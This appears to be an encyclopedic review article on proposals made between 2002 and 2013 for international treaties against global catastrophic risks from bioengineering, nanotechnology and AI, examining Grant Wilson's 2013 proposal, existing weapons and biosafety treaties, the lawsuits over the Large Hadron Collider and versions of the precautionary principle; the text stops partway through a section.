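# International-law proposals before 2015 for preventing global catastrophes from emerging technologies

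## The proposals and the international law behind them

Between 2002 and 2013, a handful of lawyers, bioethicists and arms-control writers proposed new international agreements to keep emerging technologies from causing a global catastrophe. They worried mainly about bioengineering (redesigning living organisms), nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of billionths of a metre) and, in a few cases, artificial intelligence (AI). Some wanted an outright ban on one line of research. Others wanted a treaty that would start with almost no duties and add them later, or a regulator with power over several technologies. States adopted none of these proposals, but the same problems have come back since 2023, when people began drafting treaties on AI.

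The fullest proposal is in Grant Wilson's *Minimizing global catastrophic and existential risks from emerging technologies through international law* (2013). Wilson, a lawyer, argued that bioengineering already posed a catastrophic risk, that nanotechnology and AI would pose one later, and that existing treaties did too little about any of them. He proposed one binding treaty to cover all three.

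### Two kinds of risk

Wilson took his two central terms from *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. A global catastrophic risk is one that could cause "serious damage to human well-being" on a global scale. Bostrom and Ćirković set no exact threshold, but said that an event that killed 10 million people would qualify and one that killed 10,000 would not, which leaves the cases in between undecided. The event must affect at least several parts of the world, but not necessarily every country. The 1918 influenza pandemic and the two world wars count.

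An existential risk is the extreme case of a global catastrophic risk, one that could make humans extinct or severely and permanently reduce the quality of human life. Wilson adds that such an event must be global in scope, "terminal" in intensity and permanent in effect. These criteria fit extinction better than a severe, permanent decline in quality of life.

One of Wilson's examples shows the difference between a global catastrophe and an existential one. Manufacturers already put nanomaterials, ordinary substances reduced to minute particles, into sunscreen, paint and tennis rackets. If these particles spread through consumer goods worldwide and then proved highly toxic, the damage could be a global catastrophe. Wilson does not think it would be an existential one, because toxic substances are unlikely to wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. He puts weapons built with much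 more advanced nanotechnology in both categories.

Wilson includes "low-probability" in his definition of an existential risk, yet on the same page he reports that the scientist Martin Rees gives humanity a fifty percent chance of extinction before the 22nd century, citing a magazine review of Rees's book. A likely danger can still be existential, so a treaty that copied the phrase would exclude the most likely disasters.

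### How international law is made

National law comes from statutes, agency rules and case law. Abbott (2011), in *An International Framework Agreement on Scientific and Technological Innovation and Regulation*, found that international law has little equivalent to these. There is no global legislature, and no global version of the US Food and Drug Administration or Environmental Protection Agency that can write effective rules for companies and researchers. The World Health Organization can adopt regulations that apply to states, but only on narrow subjects, and states can usually opt out. International courts play a smaller role than national ones, and the International Court of Justice has traditionally not treated its past judgments as binding precedent.

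The remaining sources are treaties and custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. States usually join by ratification, which is formal consent after signature. Many treaties also take effect only after a set number of states have joined. Both conditions cause problems. The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity obliges its parties to control the risks of modified organisms, but the United States, which has some of the most advanced bioengineering in the world, is not a party and so is not bound by it. A 2010 agreement on liability for damage from such organisms needed forty parties to take effect, and in April 2012 Wilson counted two, the Czech Republic and Latvia.

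Wilson (2012) overstates the point about non-members in *Emerging Technologies*, a plain-language summary of his argument, by writing that the United States had ratified none of three treaties relevant to bioengineering. It had not ratified the biodiversity convention or its protocol on biosafety, but it is a party to the third treaty, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. Custom can bind states that never signed a treaty, an apparent advantage here, but Abbott objects that it usually develops slowly and works best for relatively simple rules that directly concern states, such as the width of the territorial sea or the immunity of diplomats. Laboratory work on engineered viruses is complex and does not concern states as directly as diplomacy or naval activity does,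 and a new technology offers hardly any state practice from which a rule could develop.

Soft law consists of codes of conduct, guidelines, declarations and resolutions that are meant to guide behaviour but carry no legal obligation. For example, the World Health Assembly has passed a resolution that "urges" states to improve laboratory biosafety. Wilson concludes that such measures are too weak to rely on when the possible loss is so large. In *A Framework Convention for Nanotechnology?*, Abbott, Marchant and Sylvester (2006) saw more use in them, arguing that states can begin with non-binding texts, add to them over time, and turn them into a treaty once enough states have accepted them.

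Abbott therefore concluded that direct regulation at the international level "is not a realistic option" and that international bodies should aim to coordinate and steer what national governments do. Two years later, Wilson proposed a body of experts with regulatory authority over every state that joined his treaty, and named the US Environmental Protection Agency as a possible model. This is very nearly the institution Abbott had said the international system lacks. Wilson did not answer Abbott's objection, and nothing in his footnotes suggests he knew of it.

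### What prompted the proposals

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief technologist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* magazine about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. He argued that these technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, who would need little beyond knowledge, and that some of the products might copy themselves. He contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and with chemical and biological weapons programmes, which tended to need large-scale activity.

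Joy rejected defences as a solution. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had suggested a kind of immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would destroy dangerous ones. Joy objected that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself. He thought the only realistic course was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge.

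Much of the early treaty literature responds to Joy's essay. Howard (2002), in *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, quotes it at length and defends it against Gary Stix of *Scientific American*, who had dismissed Joy's fear of runaway self-copying machines and said the real danger lay in chemical and biological weapons. Howard points out that Joy had worried about those weapons too. Nanotechnology might make biological weapons far more destructive even if self-copying machines are never built.

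Sean Howard, who edited the arms-control journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, was following US spending on nanotechnology. The government had launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 with $497 million, and in 2002 it requested $679 million for the following year. The Department of Defense was the second-largest recipient. Howard acknowledged that none of the money was earmarked for new weapons, but he doubted that research on military armour would remain limited to armour. He also doubted that overstretched arms-control diplomats would take up the subject unless others pushed them.

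In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007), James Hughes agreed with Joy about the danger but rejected his solution. He argued that states had never managed to prohibit a whole technology that also had valuable uses, and that a ban would stop defensive work too, such as vaccine research. He wanted international regulation backed by inspection and sanctions.

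The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. Its parties spent seven years negotiating one, until the Bush administration abandoned the talks in 2001. Hughes and Wilson both cite this failure as evidence that existing law was weak, but Hughes mistakenly writes that the United States withdrew from the convention itself, when it had left only the negotiations.

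The third prompt came late and is relevant mainly to Wilson. In September 2011 the Dutch scientist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets. A laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had also produced a highly transmissible form. The natural virus had killed about 60 percent of people with reported infections, but it spread so poorly between humans that it had caused 346 deaths in total. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Nature* and *Science* not publish the findings in full. The journals complied, although the board could not compel them to, and the studies were published later with the board's support.

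To Wilson, the episode showed that the safeguards were voluntary at every stage. Another scientist or journal could legally have refused to cooperate.

Wilson repeats an estimate that a seasonal flu as deadly as H5N1 would kill 20 million Americans a year, about one in fifteen. If 60 percent of those infected died, roughly one American in nine would have to catch the virus to produce that toll, which is not unusual for influenza. The 60 percent figure is the weak part, and Wilson himself says it is too high because many infections went unreported. But a tenth of that death rate would still mean two million American deaths a year, so the case for concern does not depend on the exact figure.

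### The six proposals

A further proposal arose instead from concern about human cloning and genetic changes that people would pass on to their children. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi made it in *Protecting the Endangered Human*, published in the *American Journal of Law & Medicine* in 2002 (Wilson's footnote has 2001). As Wilson summarises their argument, altered humans might come to regard unaltered ones as inferior, or unaltered humans might strike first out of fear, and either could end in genocide.

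The table compares the six proposals. A framework convention, which appears twice, is a binding treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures and leaves most specific duties to later agreements called protocols. General AI means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans do.

| Proposal | Year | Technology | Form of agreement | General AI covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annas, Andrews and Isasi | 2002 | Human cloning and inheritable genetic changes | Treaty of prohibition | No |
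| Howard | 2002 | Nanotechnology | "Inner Space Treaty" on the pattern of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, with a stricter alternative | No |
| Abbott and colleagues | 2006 | Nanotechnology | Framework convention with later protocols | No |
| Hughes | 2007 | Genetic, molecular and information technologies | Global regulatory regime with verification and sanctions; no single treaty model | Yes, as "machine minds" |
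| Abbott | 2011 | Emerging technologies in general | Framework convention with later protocols | Not by name; his list includes robotics and information technology |
| Wilson | 2013 | Bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI, with room for others | One comprehensive binding treaty | Yes, including AI beyond human ability |

Only Hughes and Wilson name AI with human-level or greater intelligence as a danger that international law should deal with, and neither treats it as the most pressing one. Hughes calls it the most speculative of the three threats he takes from Joy. Wilson writes that AI at the time was nowhere near posing a catastrophic risk.

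The six proposals in the table hardly formed a debate. They appeared in a journal of law and medicine, an arms-control magazine, a legal news service for environmental lawyers, an anthology on the ethics of nanotechnology, a book on law and technological change, and a student-edited environmental law journal. Wilson, writing last, cites Annas and his co-authors but not Howard, Hughes or either of the two framework-convention proposals. But Hughes cites a 2006 paper by Gary Marchant and Douglas Sylvester, who were Abbott's co-authors that year.

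Direct replies were few. A few months after Howard's article, Gsponer (2002) endorsed his call in the same journal, in *From the Lab to the Battlefield?*, and discussed the use of nanotechnology in new nuclear weapons. The framework convention for nanotechnology drew two short responses when Abbott and colleagues published a later version. Lynn Bergeson saw the logic of the idea but questioned the timing, and David Rejeski liked it but worried about competitive pressure and government inaction. Neither of them disputed the design, but they doubted that governments would pursue it.

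Rabitz (2025) has since offered a theoretical basis for that doubt. In *A theory of international technology regulation*, he argues that uncertainty about a new technology, together with the unequal distribution of material capacities among states, creates a collective action problem severe enough to rule out robust cooperation. He adds that international relations theorists in his tradition have been slow to take up the subject. If he is right, the proposals called for states to act when cooperation was least likely, before anyone knew how dangerous the technologies were.

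### Wilson's article and its text

Wilson held a law degree from Lewis & Clark Law School and was a professional associate at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which researches risks of this kind. GCRI announced the article as its first research paper accepted for peer-reviewed publication. The article appeared in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal*, volume 31, number 2, pages 307 to 364.

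The text available online is Wilson's manuscript, which is numbered from 1 to 42, so its page numbers don't match the journal's. The manuscript also predates the journal's fact-checking. In the comments under GCRI's announcement, one reader objected that Wilson had wrongly described the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, as an organisation that taught students and developed AI. Wilson replied that all versions now had the correction, but the copy in GCRI's archive still contains the error on page 17. Another reader noted that sarin is a chemical weapon, and the archived copy still lists the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway among attacks with biological weapons. Neither mistake affects the legal argument, but readers should check the article's incidental facts in the journal before relying on them.

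## Checking whether existing treaties already cover the technology

Anyone who proposes a new treaty first has to show that existing ones leave something out, which mostly takes close reading. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, readers must interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's purpose.

Wilson applies these rules to each of the bioengineering treaties in turn. He never lists his tests, but he repeatedly asks whether the wording covers the dangerous activity, whether it obliges states to do anything specific, whether anyone can enforce the obligation, and whether the states that matter have joined. He too quickly treats a failure on any of these as a reason for new law. States do need new wording if the existing wording misses the activity, but if the problem is that the United States hasn't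 joined, it may not join a new treaty either.

### Laboratory organisms and the biodiversity treaties

The Convention on Biological Diversity aims to conserve living species, promote their sustainable use and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. It is a poor fit for bioterrorism and the redesign of human beings, but a better one for laboratory accidents, because Article 8(g) obliges parties to have means to "regulate, manage or control" the risks from the use and release of living modified organisms.

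The convention does not define such organisms, so Wilson borrows a definition from the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which the convention's parties adopted in 2000. The definition covers any living organism with a new combination of genetic material produced by modern biotechnology, which includes an engineered flu virus. He argues that keeping the virus in a laboratory, though not a "release", is a "use", because the Protocol has a category of "contained use" for work inside closed facilities.

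This reading has two weak points. Wilson justifies the borrowing with a Vienna Convention rule on instruments that states make in connection with a treaty's conclusion, but the Protocol came more than seven years after the 1992 convention. He also does not address a condition in Article 8(g), which covers only organisms "likely to have adverse environmental impacts" that could affect biodiversity, with human health as an additional consideration. A modified bird flu would probably meet that condition because it threatens birds, but a virus dangerous only to humans might not.

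Even if Article 8(g) applies, it achieves little, because parties need to act only as far as is possible and appropriate, and the convention contains no laboratory safety requirements, training rules or monitoring. Wilson adds that the convention has no enforcement mechanism.

The Cartagena Protocol is more detailed, and its definition of a living organism explicitly includes viruses. Wilson's main objection is that the Protocol is about trade. He quotes Article 4 as covering the "transboundary development, handling, transport, use, transfer and release" of modified organisms, and argues that "transboundary" applies to every word in the list. On that reading, the Protocol does not cover a deadly virus that stays in one country's laboratory.

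The quotation is wrong. Article 4 refers to "transboundary movement, transit, handling and use". The longer list comes from Article 2(2), which does not contain the word "transboundary". It obliges parties to ensure that the development and handling of modified organisms prevent or reduce risks to biodiversity, so the Protocol does impose a duty that covers domestic laboratory work. Wilson's conclusion still largely holds, because Article 2(2) is about as vague as Article 8(g).

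If an organism escapes and crosses a border, Article 17 of the Protocol requires the state where it escaped to notify the countries affected, but notification is of little use once a pandemic has begun. Article 16 requires "appropriate measures" to prevent such escapes, but each government decides which risks are acceptable. The Protocol's own technical experts acknowledge in their guidance that politicians typically make this decision and that it varies from country to country.

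Wilson's best argument against the Protocol is that countries can reasonably differ over genetically modified maize, but not over how much risk to accept from a contagious virus, because one government's mistake could kill people everywhere.

However, he gives a poor example of the Protocol's parties disagreeing about acceptable risk. He contrasts the United States, Argentina and Canada, which grow most of the world's modified crops, with Europe and Japan, but the first three are not parties. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* listed 173 parties in July 2026, still without those three, Australia or Russia.

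The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, a liability agreement, had two parties when Wilson checked. It took effect on 5 March 2018 and now has 55 parties, including the European Union, India, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not China or the United States.

Under the liability protocol, states must require whoever controls a modified organism to respond when it causes damage after crossing a border. Wilson objected that this comes too late for a global catastrophe. The protocol has one preventive rule, which he quotes as applying when there is a "significant likelihood" of damage. He dismissed it too, arguing that a low-probability catastrophe would never qualify. But IISD's *Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress for LMOs Enters into Force* (2018), a notice from an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, gives the threshold as a "sufficient likelihood". That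 wording is looser, and a regulator could argue that a small chance of enormous harm is sufficient, though Wilson's objection about timing still stands.

### Weapons law and peaceful research

Article I of the BWC bans developing, producing or possessing biological agents and toxins in kinds or amounts that no peaceful purpose, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it, can justify. Because the ban depends on purpose and not on a list of agents, it also covers new organisms made for hostile use. Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, report that the parties have repeatedly affirmed that the ban applies to all relevant scientific advances.

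The same test exempts the research that worried Wilson most. Many scientists defended the H5N1 experiments as preparation for a natural mutation of the virus, which is a protective purpose. Article I permits such work no matter how deadly the resulting virus is, and contains no rule on how securely a laboratory must hold that virus.

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to help others acquire biological weapons, directly or indirectly. Wilson thinks this might cover letting scientists publish dangerous methods, but Article X protects the exchange of materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. A paper explaining how to make a virus more contagious would therefore usually be lawful, even if a terrorist could follow it. The parties called for safer laboratories in 2006 and for voluntary codes of conduct in 2011. Neither call is binding, and the convention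 still has no inspection system.

Wilson's check omits Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which, as Rhodes and Kemp note, addresses the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to non-state groups. It binds every UN member, including those that never joined the BWC, so international law on bioterrorism was somewhat stronger than his account suggests. The resolution does much less about accidents in legitimate laboratories.

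He also complained that the BWC had only 165 parties, a figure he took from a 2006 conference document. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 189 as of December 2025, and CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, counts eight states still outside. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* gives 190 parties. By any of these counts, membership is no longer a serious weakness, but wider membership does not narrow the exemption for peaceful research.

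### Heritable changes to humans

The clearest prohibition Wilson found is in the Council of Europe's Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of descendants. The treaty's explanatory report acknowledges that altering the genome could endanger the whole species, so the drafters had something like an existential risk in mind.

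The ban depends on the aim of an intervention, so a treatment that accidentally altered a patient's descendants would not breach it. Wilson does not discuss this limit. He objects instead that the treaty covers too few countries. In 2012 he counted 29 of the Council's 47 members as parties, and no country outside the Council was bound by it.

The political theorist Francis Fukuyama had suggested that re-engineering the essence of humanity might be a crime against humanity. Wilson tested whether making heritable changes would qualify under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. The statute requires a widespread or systematic attack "directed against any civilian population". Wilson accepts that an attack need not involve force, so a research programme might conceivably be one. But scientists trying to improve the human body are not directing anything against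 a population. If altered humans later oppressed unaltered ones, that would be a consequence of the research, not its purpose. This argument seems right, and a prosecutor would struggle to persuade a court otherwise.

Baum and Wilson (2013), in *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering*, repeated that bioengineering "does not fall neatly" within the biodiversity convention, the Cartagena Protocol or the BWC. The phrase obscures an important difference, which is that the biodiversity treaties cover a good deal of laboratory work but impose few requirements on it, whereas the BWC imposes firm requirements but exempts most of that work.

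### Nanotechnology and the Geneva Protocol

Wilson called nanotechnology "essentially unregulated" in international law. Another lawyer had already examined part of that question and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

In 2005 the US Army's Environmental Policy Institute described a hypothetical attack on soldiers in a city. Canisters fall from the rooftops and the soldiers collapse as if from nerve gas, but the detectors do not go off and the antidotes fail. The weapon is a nanomaterial designed to act like a chemical agent without being one. The institute recommended that someone determine whether such "nanomachines" are legally chemical weapons. Evan Wallach, a judge on the US Court of International Trade, took up the question in *A Tiny Problem with Huge Implications* (2009). He found it easy to answer for two sorts of weapon and harder for another.

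The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention most easily covers known poisons ground into smaller particles and tiny carriers that deliver poisons to cells. It defines a toxic chemical by its "chemical action on life processes", whatever its origin or method of production, so a nerve agent ground into smaller particles is still a toxic chemical. The convention also bans devices designed to do harm by releasing toxic chemicals, and the carriers fit that description. Similar carriers that already deliver cancer drugs remain lawful because their purpose is medical.

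The hard case is what Wallach calls a nanomimic, a device that reproduces the effect of a poison by other means. This is the "nanobot" of popular speculation, and many scientists doubt that anyone could build one. A nanomimic that works mechanically may not be a chemical, so Wallach turns to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use in war of poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices". He treats the Protocol as incorporated into both the chemical and the biological weapons conventions.

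Wallach's argument depends on what the drafters meant by "devices". If they meant gas cylinders and shells, the phrase does not cover nanobots. Wallach argues from the history that they meant the weapons themselves. The phrase came from the Treaty of Versailles, after a war in which armies had used fine particles that passed through gas masks. When drafters of that period wanted to ban a delivery device, they named it, as they did with flamethrowers. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has its own ban on delivery devices, so the older phrase must refer to something else.

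Wallach acknowledges that the Geneva Protocol bans only use in war, so a state might still build and stockpile nanomimics. He replies first that any such device would eventually harm its victim through a chemical or biological process, which makes it functionally equivalent to a banned weapon. Second, he argues that the duty to interpret treaties in good faith forbids a state to escape a ban by building a machine designed to imitate a banned weapon. His case depends mainly on the second reply, since he admits that whether functional equivalence is enough is "largely a matter of good faith".

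Robert Pinson examined the same two weapons conventions in a 2004 law-journal article and concluded that states needed a new treaty. Wallach summarises his reasoning in a footnote. Pinson noted that the BWC bans toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so a harmful nanorobot could count as a toxin. But the convention seems to concern biological organisms, and he thought only exact replicas of known agents would fall under it beyond doubt. He also expected that any country could claim its nanotechnology was not "chemical" under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Wallach calls this analysis "jejune" and objects that Pinson overlooked both the phrase about analogous devices and the most likely case, ordinary poisons made smaller.

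The objections are fair, but the two lawyers disagree less than the tone suggests. Both see an ambiguity. Pinson expects states to exploit it, while Wallach says that doing so would break the law. The history in Wallach's own article favours Pinson. In 1915 Germany argued that the existing ban on gas projectiles did not cover gas released from cylinders. The United States defended its use of tear gas in Vietnam by appealing to the French text of the Geneva Protocol, to which it was not yet a party. States could argue similarly about nanobots.

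Wallach partly concedes the point. He says that a new treaty would waste time and effort, and criticises Howard for overlooking the option of amending the conventions. He drafts an amendment that adds "their equivalents including any analogous devices" to the definitions in both, but insists that the words are legally unnecessary. Others considered the matter less settled. *Nanotechnology and the International Law of Weaponry* (2010) found that no specific international regulation covers nano-weapons comprehensively. Article 36 (2020), an organisation that works on weapons law, was still urging states to cooperate with the two conventions to bring nanomaterials under whichever regime is appropriate.

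Wallach's conclusion applies only to weapons that act directly on human bodies. He sets aside nanoscale machines that would jam ball bearings or attack crops, and he does not consider accidents. Weapons treaties do not cover toxic particles spreading through consumer goods, one of the dangers Wilson had in mind, unless someone spreads them as a weapon. Wilson's description "essentially unregulated" may therefore be nearly accurate for accidents, but it is wrong for weapons.

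### The missing check for AI

Wilson examines bioengineering alone because, he says, it was the only one of his three technologies to pose an immediate risk and the other two were essentially unregulated. The immediate risk is a good reason to begin with bioengineering. But establishing that the others were unregulated requires a treaty-by-treaty check, and he offers none for AI. This omission matters because the supposed lack of regulation is one of his grounds for a treaty covering all three technologies.

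Anyone checking in 2013 whether existing treaties covered AI would probably have had to consider each use separately, much as Wallach divided nanotechnology by mechanism. A state that used AI to design a biological weapon would breach the BWC, just as it would if it relied on human scientists. Autonomous weapons could come under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which allows states to add protocols on new types of weapon. General AI, the subject of Wilson's most extreme scenarios, does not clearly fall under any treaty of that period.

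Rhodes and Kemp later did something similar in a survey first published as a report in 2019. They count only the loss of at least a tenth of the world's population as a global catastrophe, a much higher threshold than Wilson's. They found that talks on autonomous weapons had produced no rules and that cyberwarfare had almost none, apart from a non-binding manual endorsed by NATO members and an agreement among six states. They also found that no international law directly governed the development of high-level machine intelligence, their term for something close to general AI. Some lawyers have argued that the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could extend its mandate to many AI systems, but Rhodes and Kemp thought this politically unlikely.

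So Wilson was probably right about general AI, though he had not shown it. Rhodes and Kemp's survey predates the binding AI instruments that states have concluded since 2024, so it cannot establish whether treaties cover the technology today. Even where a treaty exists, it may not be enough. Rhodes and Kemp judge international law's coverage of nuclear weapons and climate change usually inadequate, often because it lacks clear enforcement.

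Another way to challenge the claim of a gap is to look beyond treaties about particular technologies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argues that states already have a duty to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. It treats the precautionary principle, which permits or requires protective measures while the science is still uncertain, as a general principle of international law. Combined with the right to life in human rights law, this principle would oblige governments to regulate before any harm occurs.

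If this is correct, AI was never wholly unregulated, and states that do nothing may already be in breach. But the duty has the same defect Wilson found in Article 8(g) of the biodiversity convention. It would require governments to regulate AI without specifying which systems to restrict or what safeguards to impose, so two governments could adopt quite different rules and both claim to comply.

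## Justifying action when no hazard has been identified

Governments usually restrict a technology after it has hurt someone or tests have shown that it can. Wilson wanted them to restrict work that had harmed nobody, because of dangers that many specialists considered impossible or too unlikely to matter. Since anyone can imagine a disaster, a treaty that does this needs a rule for deciding which warnings oblige a state to act. Wilson based his rule on the precautionary principle. He defended it partly by discussing a series of lawsuits in which people asked judges to stop an experiment they thought might destroy the Earth.

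### The suits against the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, makes two beams of particles collide at almost the speed of light. CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, first ran it in September 2008. Opponents feared that the collisions might produce a microscopic black hole that would grow until it absorbed the Earth, or a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would convert the matter around it into the same kind.

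In March 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii over CERN's Large Hadron Collider, relying on a US environmental law that requires federal agencies to study the effects of any "major Federal action" before taking it. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the District of Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. She ruled that the US role was too small to count as a major federal action, because the country had paid $531 million towards the collider's $5.84 billion cost and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's council. She also held that two European documents the plaintiffs had cited, one of them on the precautionary principle, were not part of US law. She added that Congress had not passed the environmental law so that scientists could continue their debate about the collider in court.

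In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal on appeal, but on a different ground. To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must show an injury, a link between that injury and the defendant's conduct, and a likelihood that a ruling would remedy it. The judges found that Wagner could show none of these. An injury requires a "credible threat of harm", and he had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". Even a credible threat would not have been enough, because CERN controlled the collider and the US government did not. The plaintiffs had never properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so no order would have bound it.

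Wilson discusses only the first of these failures. He concludes that catastrophic risks are "nearly impossible to challenge" in US courts unless judges consider how large the harm would be. The ruling is weaker evidence for this than he suggests, because the case would have failed even if the judges had taken the danger seriously. It is also unpublished, so later courts need not follow it. But the requirement of a credible threat comes from settled case law, so someone who sued an American laboratory over an engineered virus would also have to meet it.

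In Europe, the biochemist Otto Rössler and other opponents complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the experiment violated the right to life and the right to private and family life. The Science 2.0 blog post *stop cern euro court action slips and slides forward* reported that the court refused an emergency order on 29 August 2008, after three days. The court had yet to rule on the right to life when CERN was about to start the machine, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. Wilson reports that the court sent its refusal in a brief email without reasons, and that he could find nothing further about the case.

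### The German test for apocalyptic harm

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave the fullest reasons in its order BVerfG (2010). A German citizen living in Zurich wanted her government, one of CERN's twenty member states, to press for limiting the collider's energy to the level that older accelerators had already reached. She relied on the constitutional right to life, which obliges the state to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them.

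The judges accepted much of the principle behind her case. They held that the greater the possible harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. Current scientific and technical knowledge must practically rule out harm of "apocalyptic" proportions. If scientists are discussing a comprehensible way such a disaster could happen, or experts cannot fully rule one out, the government must take precautions and stop contributing to the risk.

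The claimant lost because the judges found that she had not described such a route. CERN's defenders had pointed out that cosmic rays have always collided with air molecules in similar ways without any harm, and that certain dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them. She relied on further ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", which by her own account nobody had published or worked out even in outline. The judges required anyone giving a warning to address the evidence against it. They would not waive this requirement even when the alleged harm was enormous, because anyone could then stop any research project by inventing a disaster to fit it. They said that some uncertainty always remains beyond such reasonable doubts, and that everyone in a society that depends on science has to bear it.

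Wilson describes this case less accurately. He is roughly right that the court rejected the theories as unsubstantiated, but he also says it recommended a conference on the collider's safety, and the order contains no such recommendation. His source is an interview Rössler gave in August 2008, eighteen months before the judges ruled. He also describes the claimant as a biochemist whom some call the father of chaos theory, which sounds like a description of Rössler himself.

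Wilson infers from these cases that neither national nor international courts can deal with technologies whose dangers are improbable but enormous. He notes that the judges had no scientific expertise and dismissed the claims before any expert faced cross-examination. He adds that US judges ask whether scientific evidence is testable and whether other scientists generally accept it. Warnings of a global catastrophe tend to fail both tests, because nobody is allowed to run the experiment that would test them and usually only a minority of scientists believes them.

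In its order, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court did adjust the required probability to the size of the harm, which Wilson thought courts failed to do. But the judges also held that the government, not the courts, must weigh conflicting scientific opinions, so a claimant with a better-developed theory could still have lost if the government had responsibly considered and rejected it.

Wilson's stronger complaint is that CERN's own scientists wrote almost all of the safety reports. A German appeal court in Münster also rejected a claim against the collider, basing its decision on CERN's reports of 2003 and 2008, according to an official statement quoted in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. Wilson therefore wants an independent assessment to be compulsory. The conflict of interest alone justifies this. He weakens his case by adding that a faulty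 connection between two magnets shut the collider for 14 months, because that fault is not evidence that CERN had misunderstood black holes.

The collider is also an unusual example of an untested danger, because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions many times. There is no similar natural record for a virus that nobody has made before.

### Three readings of the precautionary principle

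The precautionary principle, which Wilson wanted in his proposed treaty, has no agreed wording. He cites the law professor Cass Sunstein, who counted at least twenty definitions, and he sorts the versions in treaties by what they require of states.

A negative version of the precautionary principle rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Wilson's example is Article 3(3) of the 1992 UN climate convention, under which a lack of full scientific certainty "should not be used as a reason for postponing" measures against climate change. A government that does nothing for another reason, such as cost, does not go against this sentence, and the word "should" makes it only a recommendation. Wilson leaves out the preceding sentence, which recommends that parties "take precautionary measures", so the article also encourages action. But neither sentence obliges anyone to act, so his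 objection still holds.

An exception lets a state take a precaution that another rule would forbid. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, members must generally base trade restrictions on science. Article 5.7 lets them restrict imports provisionally when "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient", if they seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Wilson objects, as he did to the Cartagena Protocol, that each country then chooses its own level of protection. He would keep the exception only to protect states from trade complaints when they block dangerous products.

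He chooses an affirmative version, which calls for states to act while the science is uncertain. His model is the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). He quotes a rule that parties "shall", in cases of uncertainty, "act in the best interest of the conservation of the species", which he cites as Annex 4 of the 1973 convention. He contrasts the binding "shall" with the climate convention's "should".

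However, the wording comes from an annex to Resolution Conf. 9.24, not from the convention, which has appendices and no Annex 4. The parties adopted the resolution in 1994 to guide their decisions about listing species. Such resolutions are recommendations, even when they contain the word "shall". Wilson's only example of an obligatory precautionary rule is therefore soft law, which he had rejected as too weak for catastrophic risks. The resolution still has some practical force, because the listings it guides bind all parties that do not formally opt out.

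Wilson's discussion of the precautionary principle does not mention a better precedent, the 1992 convention that protects the North-East Atlantic, known as OSPAR. Its parties, a group of European states and the European Union, must apply the principle and take preventive measures when there are "reasonable grounds for concern" that pollution may cause harm, even without conclusive evidence. This binding rule is almost exactly the one Wilson proposed, although it applies to a much narrower danger.

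Under CITES, parties cannot take a species straight off the list of those threatened with extinction. They must first move it to a less strict list and monitor it for a set period. A treaty on emerging technologies could relax its limits on a type of experiment in similar stages, although Wilson does not develop the idea.

The law professors who argued in 2025 that precaution is already a general principle of international law must also choose between these versions. If the principle is only the negative version, a government that ignores the risk from AI without citing scientific uncertainty has not clearly broken it.

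### The "reasonable grounds for concern" trigger

Wilson accepted that states would probably refuse to regulate widely against "entirely 'speculative'" risks, so he looked for a standard between speculation and proof. He took the phrase "reasonable grounds for concern" from a 2000 European Commission paper on the precautionary principle.

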